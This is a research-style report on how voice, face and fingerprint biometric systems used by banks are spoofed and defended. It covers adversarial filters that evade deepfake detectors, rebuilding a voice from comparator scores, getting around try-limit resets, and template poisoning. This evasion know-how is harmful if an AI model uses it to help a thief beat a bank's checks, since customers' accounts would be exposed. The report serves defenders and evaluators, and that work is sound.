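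Pooling datasets can also make a detector look more general than it is. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (Kuznetsov, Frontoni and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.9% average accuracy for a face detector trained on several datasets together. The people used for testing were different from those used for training, but because the datasets were pooled, the training data already included each one's cameras and attacks. The result is good for a system that will be used under those conditions, but it gives little information about how the detector would perform under others.

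Larger pre-trained models help when their training has preserved the evidence that distinguishes fakes. They helped with new speech fakes in ASVspoof 5, but still had error rates of about a third on unfamiliar face datasets. Developers can also combine models that learned different things. In *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) used models of general sound alongside speech models, and varied the features during training to imitate unfamiliar vocoders and recording environments. Combining helps less if the models share a weakness. When Staněk and colleagues combined their three detectors, the EER fell only from 4.0% to 3.8%, probably because heavy compression impaired all three.

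Detectors will still need periodic updates to catch new fakes, as Kuznetsov and colleagues say, but how well updating works depends on how soon the developer gets examples. The developer can generate thousands of fakes in a day if a new cloning program is public, but if a criminal group keeps its software private, the developer has to wait for victims to report thefts and for the bank to find the recordings. If the detector misses the new fakes, it also raises no alarms that would help anyone find them.

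Training on examples of a fake may not be enough either. JIIOV's fingerprint detector missed almost half of the fakes made from prints left on phone screens, although its training data came partly from competitions that included such fakes. An update can also make a detector less accurate on other samples, as fine-tuning did for some of the iris models. Before installing an update, a bank should test the new version on the old fakes, on at least one kind of fake that the developer left out of training, and on recent calls from its own customers.

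## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Suppose the bank trains its spoof detector on clones from ten voice-cloning programs. A thief who uses one of those ten makes a fixed attack, which the developers could prepare for. A thief who uses an eleventh program because it is cheap makes an unseen attack. An adaptive attacker tries many programs and settings, finds which clones the detector misses, and uses those.

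The attacker can search by simple trial and error. If the detector misses 2% of clones and he can test 100 variants on a copy of it, he has an 87% chance of finding at least one that passes, assuming the variants succeed or fail independently. The detector's average miss rate is still 2%, but he will play the bank a variant that has already passed on the copy.

The company Resemble AI searches for weaknesses in its own speech detector. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes the software it uses, which combines everyday changes to a recording, such as compression, noise and echo. The software looks for sequences of changes that make the detector err but leave the speech intelligible and the speaker's identity intact. Some sequences did this reliably, and the company now retrains the detector on them.

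### Slight changes that make a classifier err

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model errs. If *x* is the original input, *y* its true label and δ the change, the attacker looks for

max over δ of Loss(*x* + δ, *y*), with no entry of δ larger than ε

The loss measures how wrong the model is, and ε keeps the change small.

A hypothetical detector helps explain why a small change can be enough. It adds up 10,000 measurements of the sound, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that moves every measurement up or down by 0.01 typically shifts the total by only 0.01, because most of the effects cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each move so that all the effects add up, which shifts the total by 1, or 100 times as much as noise of the same size. Real detectors are more complicated, but testing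 them with random noise is still a poor guide to what a chosen change can do.

How well the attacker can choose depends on his access to the system. Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023), in *AdvBiom*, sort attacks on face recognition in roughly this way:

| Access | What the attacker can learn |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge | Which change misleads the model most, by calculation |
| Scores | Whether each change brought him closer to acceptance |
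| Accept-or-reject answers | Only whether a try crossed the threshold |
| A substitute model | What misleads his own model, and perhaps the target too |

Deb and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have full knowledge of a system such as an airport's. Full knowledge is more plausible if a company builds its product on a model that anyone can download.

### From tailored noise to a single filter

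Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, made the first such attacks on speech spoof detectors. They built three detectors modelled on strong entries in that year's ASVspoof challenge, with EERs of 4% to 6%. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and made the largest changes allowed, the EERs rose to between 87% and 93%. Five listeners who tried to tell altered recordings from the originals were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. With the smallest changes, the EERs were only 6% to 17%.

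Liu and colleagues computed a separate change for each recording, so an attacker could not use their method while answering questions on the telephone. In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) replaced these changes with a single filter, which works somewhat like a fixed setting on an equaliser. The attacker fits the filter in advance to a detector and a method of faking speech, then applies it to any sentence as he speaks. The table gives the highest EER over filters of different lengths.

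| Detector | No filter | Filter fitted to this detector | Filter fitted to AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.7% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| RawNet2 | 3.3% | 22.0% | 23.9% |
| Detector with pre-trained speech model | 1.0% | 12.3% | 3.6% |

AASIST was an excellent substitute for RawNet2, whose design it partly shares, but a poor one for the detector with a pre-trained model. Filters fitted to that detector made fakes easier for AASIST to detect than unfiltered ones, lowering its EER to below 0.3%.

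The method also works on images. *2D-Malafide* (2024) describes a filter that seriously weakened recent face deepfake detectors, whether or not the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

### Two classifiers to fool at once

A fake can get an attacker into the customer's account only if it matches her voice closely enough to pass the comparator and the spoof detector classifies it as bona fide. These requirements are compatible in principle, because her own live speech meets both, but altering an imperfect clone to pass one check may make it fail the other.

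Panariello and colleagues found this with Malafide. Longer filters gave more control over the detector but added audible reverberation, and eventually the fake stopped matching the victim. When they tested a filter of moderate length on whole systems, the EER rose from 1.2% to 11.2% with AASIST as the detector. With the pre-trained detector it rose only from 1.5% to 1.6%, although a filter of the same length had raised that detector's own EER to 6.8%. Panariello and colleagues suspect that fooling the stronger detector took so much distortion that the comparator no longer matched the voice to the victim's. The whole-system figures also include ordinary impostors, which dilutes the attack's effect.

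*Malacopula* (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) tried the opposite experiment, fitting a more flexible filter to make fakes score higher with a comparator, and got a similar result. All three comparators became more vulnerable, including one not used in the fitting. But AASIST detected the filtered fakes more easily than the unfiltered ones for 11 of the 13 faking methods. The filter also lowered an automatic estimate of speech quality from mostly 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2. The recordings came from a studio, and Todisco and colleagues warn that the distortion might pass for ordinary noise on a noisy line.

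So a bank gains something by using two classifiers that respond to different evidence, but how much depends on the attacker's tools. Filtering fake speech after making it is a crude way to evade detection. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a vocoder trained against detectors, so that its speech evades them without later filtering. In a listening test, this training improved the speech. The paper also cites an earlier attack that deceived comparators and detectors together.

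In ASVspoof 5, some specialists adapted their fakes by tuning them on substitute classifiers. Some also added adversarial filters, using Malafide, Malacopula or both, as Wang and colleagues describe. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), attacks with these filters appeared only in the final test, so entrants could not train on them. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (Alavi, 2026) reports that two Malafide attacks were among the five weakest conditions even for a detector trained with many random distortions. Because the specialists tuned their attacks on the organisers' substitutes and not on the entrants' detectors, the challenge measured how well such attacks transfer to other detectors. An attacker with a copy of the detector itself could achieve more.

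### A voice reconstructed from scores

An attacker may not need a recording of the victim. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has never heard her but can submit speech under her name and see the comparator's score each time. The score measures how close the submitted voice is to her stored reference, so several scores narrow down where the reference lies, much as distances from several masts locate a telephone. The researchers trained a speech generator to turn an estimate of the reference into a voice.

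They attacked five publicly available comparators at two thresholds, the one that gives the EER and a stricter one.

| Method | Average queries, EER threshold | Average queries, stricter threshold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search over sound waves | 6,300 | 13,600 | 100% |
| New generator, adjusted after each round of scores | 300 | 800 | 100% |
| New generator, one attempt after 50 scores | 50 | 50 | 62–92%, or 17–60% at the stricter threshold |

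None of the systems included a spoof detector. In a small side test, one detector flagged the new generator's speech less often than speech from YourTTS, but Hwang and colleagues caution against concluding much from a single configuration. They tested no commercial systems because they could not get permission.

Hiding the scores is the obvious defence, but it only slows attacks. A caller to the bank hears only whether the system has accepted her, but Hwang and colleagues point out that some cloud services send scores to the app even if the screen doesn't display them. If the comparison runs on the attacker's own phone, he may be able to read the score from its memory. Attacks can also work without scores. Hwang and colleagues list an earlier voice attack that used only accept-or-reject answers and needed at least 10,000 of them, as well as a recording of the victim. Deb and colleagues cite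 an attack of this kind on face recognition that needed at least 1,000 answers.

Limiting tries works well against all of these attacks if every query counts as a try on the customer's account. A limit of five failures rules out even the 50-query attack, and if the scores are also hidden, the thief learns almost nothing from five rejections. But if a successful login by the customer resets the count, the thief can fail four times between any two of her logins without reaching the limit, and so fit 50 queries around 13 logins. The bank can prevent this by counting failures over months, but it will then lock out more honest customers with bad lines. Neither limiting tries nor hiding scores affects a thief who practises on a substitute and calls only once.

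### A pattern on a live face

Deb and colleagues also review attacks in which a person wears the adversarial change to match someone else. Researchers have printed patterns on eyeglass frames, hat stickers and patches around the eyes, and have projected patterns onto faces with light. Because the wearer is a live person, a spoof detector that checks for depth, warmth or a pulse would find all of them in the uncovered part of his face. It may therefore offer little protection unless it also recognises the pattern as suspicious.

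The attacks with glasses and hat stickers relied on full knowledge of the comparator, but a more recent adversarial mask for impersonation did not. Deb and colleagues object that a human guard would notice these items. Glasses are probably the hardest to object to, and nobody is watching when a thief unlocks a stolen phone. The printed pattern must also work in changing light and as the head turns. Simulated loudspeaker playback posed a similar problem for master voices, and including it in the optimisation partly solved it, so an attacker can partly plan for physical conditions.

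### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training adds misleading inputs to the training data. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the examples as they are, whereas adversarial training aims for

min over detectors of the average over recordings of [max over allowed changes of the error]

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested adversarial training on two early fake-speech detectors. Adversarial changes had cut their accuracy from almost 100% to 48% and 37%. After adversarial training, their accuracy was 92% and 99% on changes produced by the same method as in training. The test recordings also came from faking methods the detectors had seen in training, so the experiment didn't show whether the protection would extend to other adversarial or faking methods.

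Alavi's experiments from November 2026 suggest that it extends only partly. Alavi used a detector with a pre-trained speech model and attacked each trained version with a Malafide filter fitted to that version. The table gives EERs, averaged over five training runs, for ASVspoof 2019 and real-world recordings from the internet.

| Training | ASVspoof 2019, attacked | Internet, unaltered | Internet, attacked |
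|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 11.0% | 37.2% |
| With random filters | 8.7% | 13.2% | 36.7% |
| With worst-case filters | 5.1% | 13.1% | 27.8% |
| With worst-case added noise | 6.4% | 11.5% | 44.9% |

Worst-case noise protected the detector well on the familiar dataset, ASVspoof 2019, but made it more vulnerable on the internet recordings. Tests on ASVspoof 2019 alone would have made it look like a good general defence. Worst-case filters helped on both datasets, but more than a quarter of decisions on attacked internet recordings were still wrong, and errors on unaltered speech increased.

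Most of these comparisons were exploratory. In the first study with hypotheses fixed in advance, worst-case filters did no better than random ones. A second study of this kind, with ten training runs and smaller filters, found an EER of 28.7% against 36.7% on the attacked internet recordings.

Changing how the final version of a detector is chosen is simpler and may work as well. Developers usually save several versions during training and keep the one that does best on a validation set. In a smaller experiment, Alavi chose the version partly by its errors on unfamiliar fakes, with and without a brief attack, which favoured much earlier versions. The standard detector's EER under attack fell from 47% to 18%, about the same as with worst-case filters, and it made half as many errors on unaltered speech. Perhaps longer training had made the detector rely more on peculiarities of its training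 fakes, which a filter can remove. The result comes from three training runs and one dataset, but the method is easy to try.

### Finding or removing the change

A bank could look for signs of tampering in the audio instead of making the model more robust. *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that was trained to recognise adversarial changes but missed those made by methods absent from its training. Ordinary spoof detectors have the same weakness.

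Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, used a physical property of recordings to detect FakeBob, an attack that adds faint noise to an impostor's speech, guided by the comparator's scores. The noise is hard to notice under speech but stands out in the pauses, especially at high frequencies, where natural recordings contain little energy. A detector that measured this energy missed only one of 1,872 attack recordings and flagged none of 120 ordinary ones. Chen then gave the attacker knowledge of the detector.

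| Attack | Comparator fooled | Computing time | Missed by the noise detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 31 hours | 0% |
| Much fainter noise | 42% | 144 hours | 93% |
| No noise in 20 quiet moments | 87% | 38 hours | 60% |
| No noise in 30 quiet moments | 85% | 40 hours | 100% |

With the fainter noise, the attacker succeeded half as often and needed more than four times the computing time. Leaving the quiet moments unaltered had little effect on either. In the last two rows, Chen let the defender respond by measuring the next-quietest moment, but the detector still failed. With a threshold chosen by hand afterwards, it missed 18% of the attacks in the last row and wrongly flagged 16% of ordinary recordings.

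Chen proposed countering the fainter noise by having the system add its own noise to every recording. This cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 7% and barely affected ordinary accuracy. However, Chen had prepared the attack recordings on a system without the added noise. An attacker who knew of the defence could prepare them with the noise present, but Chen did not test this.

In 2020, Wu and colleagues smoothed the input to their two detectors, which raised accuracy under attack from 48% to 82% and from 37% to 94%, but they too assumed that the attacker did not know about the smoothing.

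Newer methods try to clean the recording with a generative model. Too much cleaning can remove the traces of synthesis that a spoof detector needs, while too little leaves the adversarial change in place. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system that adapts the amount of cleaning. On three detectors, it did better overall than nine existing defences, and it remained effective under an attack designed with knowledge of it. This is better evidence than there was for Chen's added noise or the early smoothing, but the defence's own developers carried out the attack, and other researchers have more reason to keep looking for one that works.

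### What a bound on the error probability covers

A defence that survives all these tests may still fail against the next attack. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) come closer to a guarantee in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*. They calculate an upper bound on the probability that a detector errs on speech from a given program, or on a recording after a given kind of change.

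Let *Z* be the probability that the detector assigns to the correct answer, so that it errs when *Z* is below ½. For any negative number *t*,

Pr[*Z* < ½] ≤ average of exp(*t*(*Z* − ½))

The exponential is greater than 1 whenever the detector errs and positive otherwise, so its average is at least the share of errors. Kushnir and colleagues estimate this average from thousands of random samples. They divide the samples into batches, take the highest batch average and add a safety margin, aiming for at most a one-in-a-million chance that the bound is too low. The proof applies to a value of *t* fixed in advance, but they choose the *t* that gives the lowest bound on the same samples, so the real confidence is probably somewhat lower.

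The bound was below 1% for 99% of the test recordings with a mild filter that removes high frequencies, but for fewer than 40% of them with background noise. The bounds for synthetic speech were much weaker. A fake made with the program F5 had at most a 40% chance of passing as genuine, and at most 23% after the researchers trained the detector on some of F5's output. The bound for the commercial service ElevenLabs fell from 33% to 20%, but with less confidence than the researchers had aimed for. The true error rates may be far lower, since the method can overestimate them considerably.

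Even a tight bound would apply only to random draws from the texts, voices and settings that the researchers sampled. Suppose a detector misses every clone made at one unusual speaking speed and no others, and one sample in 1,000 has that speed. A bound of 1% is then correct, but a thief who discovers the speed succeeds every time. Similarly, the false acceptance rate does not limit how often the best possible wolf succeeds. The bound also does not cover a filter fitted to the detector, or a program that nobody sampled. It does apply to thieves who use a popular program with ordinary settings and give no thought to the detector, and there may be many of them.

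### Letting the attacker move last

Attacks that predate a defence were not designed to defeat it, so testing only on them doesn't show how the defence performs against an attacker who adapts to it. To test it properly, its developers have to freeze the defence, including its threshold, and then let someone who knows fully how it works attack it. Common Criteria evaluators already do something similar when they search for a "golden fake" after the standard tests.

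The result depends on how hard the attacker tries. When Alavi let the attack run three times as long on some of the detectors trained with worst-case filters, their average EER rose from 32% to 36%. A report on a defence should state the attacker's access, time and number of queries, and include a check that the attack itself works. An attack fitted directly to a detector ought to do more damage than one borrowed from another detector. If it does less, the search for a direct attack has probably got stuck, and the result is weak evidence that the detector is robust. Alavi's detectors passed this check.

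A test that gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector overstates the immediate danger to a bank, because most thieves will know less. The journalists who got into their own accounts at Lloyds Bank and Centrelink used ordinary voice clones, which they had not adapted to any detector. A bank should first make sure that its system stops ordinary clones. But it cannot count on its detector staying secret, and a thief who has a copy can practise on it without making any calls that the bank could notice.

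## Defences that do not depend on spotting the fake

A spoof detector can only use differences that exist. Suppose half of the recordings in a test are live and half are fakes. For each possible recording, the best detector gives the answer that is more often right, and it errs whenever the less likely answer is the true one. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Provenance*, add up these unavoidable errors and get

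lowest possible error rate = (1 − *D*)/2

Here *D* is the total variation distance between live and fake recordings, the same quantity as the *d* that limits detectors required to accept 95% of live samples. It is half the sum, over all possible recordings *x*, of the difference between how often live speech and fakes produce *x*:

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*(*x* | live) − *p*(*x* | fake)|

If live speech and fakes have the same distribution, *D* is 0. If no recording could come from both, *D* is 1.

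Suppose live recordings and fakes differ only in how often they contain a breath before the first word, with 60% of live recordings and 40% of fakes containing one. Then *D* is 0.2. The best detector accepts recordings with the breath and rejects the others, so it is wrong about 40% of the live recordings and 40% of the fakes. The formula gives the same error rate, (1 − 0.2)/2 = 40%.

A thief can also edit a fake before using it. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) proves that the limit then depends on *D* between genuine images and the closest distribution of fakes that the permitted edits can produce. Keeping the detector secret does not raise this limit, but it can make the right edits harder to find.

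### How close current fakes are to the limit

Researchers can estimate *D* from detectors' results, but not from the formula. If a detector has an EER of *e*, *D* is at least 1 − 2*e*. Neural Defend's EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 puts *D* above 0.997 for those recordings, though some of that distance may come from the way researchers collected the data. *D* was not necessarily small for the social media recordings on which some detectors did little better than guessing, because a better detector might have succeeded. For now, detectors seem to fail mostly because they miss evidence that is in the recordings.

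Longer samples give a detector more evidence. If a recording contained 25 independent cues as weak as the breath, a majority vote among them would be wrong 15% of the time instead of 40%, and with 101 cues it would be wrong about 2% of the time. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), on detecting machine-written text, cites a result that reliable detection needs on the order of 1/*D*² independent samples, which is 25 for *D* = 0.2. For generated images, Agarwal and Varshney derive an error bound that falls exponentially with the number of pixels (*Limits of Deepfake Detection*, 2019).

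However, they treat pixels as independent, and neither real pixels nor successive moments of speech are. A synthesiser that produces one "s" perfectly will probably produce the next one perfectly too, so ten minutes of conversation provides much less evidence than 300 separate two-second samples, though still more than a single passphrase. McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that companies such as Pindrop are adding checks that continue during the call.

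The route a sample takes into the system can also provide evidence. Gao and colleagues prove that processing all samples in the same way, for example with the same telephone codec, can never increase *D*. *D* can increase if live and fake samples are processed differently. A clone might arrive through a virtual microphone or from a device the customer has never used, and either could leave traces even if the voice is perfect. But a thief who learns which traces the bank looks for can change his equipment.

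### A sensor that signs its samples

A bank can instead require proof that the sample was captured on the customer's phone. The phone holds a secret key, and the bank sends the phone a random number. The phone captures a sample, uses the key to sign the sample and the number together, and returns both with the signature. The bank can then reject a deepfake from a virtual webcam, however realistic it is, because it has no valid signature, and an old signed video because it was signed with a different number.

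When a central server compares the samples, NIST requires the server to authenticate the sensor or device before capture and the sample to travel over a protected channel. NIST also recommends checking the sensor's integrity, for example through attestation, a signed statement about the device's maker, condition and sensors. NIST prefers comparison on the customer's own device because attacks on a central server could affect more people.

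A signature shows which device captured a sample but not what was in front of it. If a thief plays a recording to a trusted phone, the phone signs the recording. But he has to use a loudspeaker or a screen, which can leave the usual traces of a replay. He may also be able to take control of the phone and make it sign false data.

This defence works best for fingerprint and face checks on phones, where the sensor and the comparator can be in the same device. A face check through a web browser is weaker because the website may have to work with any camera. An ordinary telephone call carries only sound, so the bank has no signature to check. The bank could move voice login into its app, but the phone's key would then be strong evidence of who is calling even without the voice.

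There are now American criteria for injection attack detection, in addition to the European specification and the planned international standard. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative has added such detection to its certification criteria for NIST's guidelines. NIST recommends that presentation attacks succeed less than 7% of the time. Its requirements on injection attacks concern the sensor and the number of tries, and don't include a maximum success rate.

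### Random challenges

A bank can ask the caller to repeat a random sentence, which defeats a thief who has only a recording of "my voice is my password". An app can ask the user to turn her head and then blink, which defeats a photograph and most stored videos. Neither request requires the system to recognise a flaw in the fake.

Random challenges worked as long as making a new fake took longer than answering the challenge. Cloned voices and live face swaps can now respond on the spot. ABA Banking Journal (2026) warns that voice-cloning attacks on banks can "adapt in real time". A random challenge still stops replays, but it should no longer count as evidence of a live customer.

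A bank could separately measure how often live fakes pass a challenge by having testers call with current software under realistic time limits. To pass, the software has to keep up with the challenge and its output still has to match the customer. The bank could also choose challenges that the software handles badly, such as passing a hand in front of the face. But checking how well the software draws the hand is another way of looking for flaws, and the next version may draw it better.

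A fingerprint reader that has enrolled all ten fingers could challenge the user to present one chosen at random. A thief with a copy of one fingerprint would then have a 10% chance of matching each request. This doesn't help against someone who has stolen border records of all ten.

Challenges work much better when the answer depends on a secret, and NIST points out that biometric characteristics are not secrets. Anyone with a good model of the customer's voice can answer every spoken challenge. The bank can instead send a random number that only her phone can sign, because signing it requires a secret key stored on the phone.

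### Several traits together

How a system combines face and voice results determines whether a thief must fake both. Singh, Singh and Ross (2019), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion*, write that systems most often combine the scores, such as by taking their mean, maximum or minimum. Other systems combine the separate decisions.

Suppose the bank averages the two scores and accepts anyone who reaches 0.5. A thief presents a spoofed face that scores 0.95 and speaks in his own voice, which scores 0.10. The average is

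(0.95 + 0.10)/2 = 0.525

so the bank accepts him, although the voice clearly isn't the customer's. With that face, a voice score of 0.05 would have been enough. Taking the maximum would be worse still, because one good fake would always suffice.

A more sophisticated rule can have the same weakness. Some systems multiply likelihood ratios, which measure how much more often genuine users produce a given score than impostors do. If the spoofed face has a ratio of 1,000 and the thief's voice has a ratio of 1/50, the product is 20, which favours accepting him. The face has a high ratio because ordinary strangers almost never score so well, but a thief with a spoofed face can.

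Singh and colleagues also describe systems that give less weight to poor samples. This helps an honest customer on a noisy street, but it gives a thief with a good fake face a reason to make his voice hard to hear. This risk is inferred from the rule; the paper does not report it.

Requiring both traits to pass stops the thief in the example. Like adding a spoof detector, it also rejects more genuine customers. If each check independently rejects 3% of them, the two together reject 5.9%. The gain in security depends on whether the two fakes succeed or fail independently. If each works 20% of the time, both work 4% of the time if they are independent, but up to 20% if they tend to succeed together. A video of the customer talking supplies both her face and her voice, so one source and one piece of software may be enough for both fakes. A fingerprint has to come from somewhere else, so pairing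 it with face or voice is safer than pairing those two with each other, unless the thief has her phone and can lift the print from the screen.

### A key in the customer's phone

NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as the customer's phone or security key. Typically, the phone creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the bank the public one. To log in, the customer unlocks the private key with her fingerprint, face or PIN, and the phone uses it to sign a random number sent by the bank, which never receives a biometric sample.

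A thief with a perfect copy of her face or voice then needs her phone as well, so he can no longer target thousands of customers remotely. If he steals the phone, the fingerprint or face check protects the key, and the weaknesses of that check matter again.

Other second factors protect less well. NIST does not count one-time codes that people type in or read out as resistant to phishing, because a thief can pose as the bank, ask the customer for the code and give it to the real bank. Personal questions are weaker still. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that the data used to answer them, such as Social Security numbers and addresses, is "all readily available".

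Phones break and get lost, so the bank also needs a way to register a new one. If callers only have to pass a voice check to do this, a thief with a cloned voice can report the phone lost and register their own, which makes the key no more secure than the voice check.

### Limits on tries

NIST lets a biometric system allow up to five consecutive failures, or ten if it has spoof detection that meets NIST's requirements. After that, the system has to impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 failures in total, or 100 with spoof detection, it has to disable the biometric. NIST lets agencies set lower limits.

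The upper bounds allow too many tries. Suppose a system only just meets NIST's recommendation, so that a good fake works 7% of the time, and the tries are independent. A thief then has a 52% chance of getting in within ten tries and a 99.9% chance within 100, which require only about 45 minutes of waiting. He also needs the customer's phone, but a bank that relies on the biometric to protect stolen phones should set a much lower limit.

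Limiting attempts also restricts what a thief can learn. Yao proves that if a detector has secret settings, an attacker who receives *q* yes-or-no answers can multiply his chance of success by at most 2^*q*. If no single fake would work against more than one in 10,000 possible settings, five answers raise his chance to at most 32 in 10,000. This bound does not help if one good clone works against most settings.

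A phone can count failed attempts itself, and only someone holding it can use up the allowed number. Limiting attempts is harder for voice login by telephone, because anyone who knows the customer's details can call and fail on purpose until the bank locks her out. NIST suggests increasing the wait as failures accumulate and checking whether the location and timing of a request fit the customer's habits.

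### NIST's rule on voice

Under NIST's final guidelines, SP 800-63B-4 (2025), face recognition must have spoof detection, fingerprint and iris recognition should have it, and voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used".

NIST does not give a separate reason alongside this rule. Its general reasons for restricting biometrics include the fact that traits are not secret and that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". These reasons also apply to faces, which NIST allows with spoof detection and a physical authenticator. A stricter rule for voices would be justified because they are easier to copy and deliver remotely, and because the bank has no trusted sensor on a telephone call. The guidelines are written for US government services, so a private bank can decide otherwise.

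OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further at a Federal Reserve conference that month. He called it "crazy" that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints and said that AI had "fully defeated" them (Fortune, 2025). The evidence supports him where voice is the only check, but it does not show that clones beat every system, since the best detectors catch almost all fakes from familiar programs.

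### Institutions that use voice login

Britain's tax authority did the opposite in the same month. HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) describes a voluntary scheme that began on 7 July 2025 and reached five phone services by November. Callers who enrol say "my voice is my password" instead of answering security questions. HMRC's stated reasons are stronger security, less fraud and shorter calls. It had reason to want shorter calls. The BBC's *HMRC to use voice recognition to speed up calls* reports that in the first 11 months of the 2023–24 financial year, HMRC's phone system cut off 43,690 people who had been waiting for 70 minutes.

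HMRC had had to delete voice data before, because it had collected the data without proper consent rather than because of cloning. City AM's *HMRC forced to delete 5m voice recordings after breaching privacy rules* reports that the deletion covered five million people's recordings from a scheme launched in 2017.

Australian agencies kept voice login after a journalist used a clone of his own voice to get into his Centrelink account in 2023. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, had said the system included liveness detection, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. The detector therefore either missed the clone or did not check that call. The agency's Hank Jongen called voice recognition "highly secure" and said staff applied additional tests in unusual circumstances, as YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government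 voice recognition* reports. More than 3.8 million Centrelink clients and 7.1 million taxpayers had registered by then. The tax office's *Privacy notice* (2026) still covers enrolling and checking voiceprints. The government uses voice login to reduce reliance on passwords, PINs and security questions, according to Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution*.

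The American broker Fidelity tells customers that voiceprints provide "a very strong level of security", and Schwab, another broker, lets customers gain access by speaking a phrase. *AI Voice Cloning*, a Schwab article for customers, quotes an expert who says there is often "no perceptible difference" between a real voice and a clone. Fidelity's claim and the expert's can both be true if the software detects differences that people miss, but Schwab's customers have no way to check whether it does.

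Other banks have added further checks to voice authentication. HSBC's commercial bank in Hong Kong uses extra controls, partly to meet the regulator's rule on multi-factor authentication, according to HSBC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Santander announced a combination of voice and phone identification in Britain, according to Finextra's *Santander introduces voice and phone ID authentication for UK phone banking*. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks that are working on combining voice with a PIN or a security question, together with deepfake detection. In *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector*, FS-ISAC, the financial industry's security network, warns about banks that allow voice authentication "without additional measures".

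### Voice as one signal among several

Not every customer can use the stronger methods. A complaint to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service concerned a man who wanted to move just over £20,000 by telephone in March 2025. NatWest needed to send him a one-time code, but he had no mobile phone. The bank allowed a later transfer after he set up voice recognition. He could not use a key stored on a phone, so his realistic alternatives to voice were a security question or a trip to a branch.

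Many thieves also don't bother with clones. According to Finextra, HSBC UK said that its system had identified over 43,000 fraudulent calls since its introduction and protected £981 million. That is about £23,000 per call, so the total presumably counts the money callers could have reached rather than what they would have taken. The figures also exclude thieves the system accepted. Even so, thousands of callers evidently failed a check that a decent clone might have passed.

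In an invented example, half of thieves use a voice clone that matches 60% of the time, and the other half use their own voices and never match.

| Result of the voice check | Genuine callers | Thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 95% | 30% |
| No match | 5% | 70% |

ABA Banking Journal cites data in which banks flagged about one call in 750 as potentially fraudulent. If that were the true rate of fraud, a voice match would lower the chance that the caller is a thief to about one in 2,400, and a mismatch would raise it to about one in 55. A mismatch is therefore much stronger evidence than a match, which is fairly weak evidence that the caller is genuine. The bank could let a matching caller hear the account balance, ask a caller who doesn't match for more proof, and require a key or a call back to a known number before any large transfer to a new payee.

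If all thieves used clones that matched as often as the customer does, the voice check would provide no information. It would still inconvenience 5% of genuine callers, and staff who trusted it might skip better checks. The case for keeping the voice check therefore weakens as clones spread. A bank can track this only by investigating frauds and recording how often the thief's voice matched.

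## How far the lessons carry over to other machine-learning systems

The record of attacks on biometric systems may be useful to people who build spam filters, malware detectors and detectors of AI-generated images. The argument is by analogy, since biometric systems also use learned classifiers that attackers want to fool. Voice, face and fingerprint recognition use different sensors and signals but fail in much the same ways, so the failures probably come from using learned classifiers against attackers rather than from anything peculiar to speech.

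### Lessons that came from other classifiers

Ideas have already passed in the opposite direction, from machine learning to biometrics. *Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) applies a framework from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems. The designer states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, then works out the attacker's best attack. *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) describes two examples, both involving faces.

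In one example, the attacker knows how the comparator works and has three photographs of the victim, perhaps from a social network. The photographs would score 0.52, 0.46 and 0.56 if used separately. The attacker instead calculates the image with the highest average similarity to all three, and this image scores 0.63.

The other attack targets a system that updates its reference as the customer's face changes. The system stores the average *c* of *n* images. Whenever a new image *x* lies within a distance *r* of *c*, it replaces *c* with

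*c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*

The attacker presents a series of fakes, each at the maximum permitted distance from the average in the direction of his own face. Each one moves the average by *r*/*n*. If *n* is 5 and his face starts 3*r* away, ten fakes bring the average within *r* of it. He can then log in with his own face if the system accepts any face it would learn from, and the customer may be locked out. In Russu's experiments, the attack also worked when the attacker had only an estimate of the victim's reference, but it took more fakes. The proposed defence restores an earlier reference if the average has drifted too far.

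Biggio and colleagues found a weakness in face recognition by drawing on research into poisoning attacks, which corrupt a classifier's training data. This supports the analogy between biometric systems and other learning systems only moderately, because the system's comparator was far simpler than a modern neural network and the flaw was in the updating rule.

### How well the premises hold

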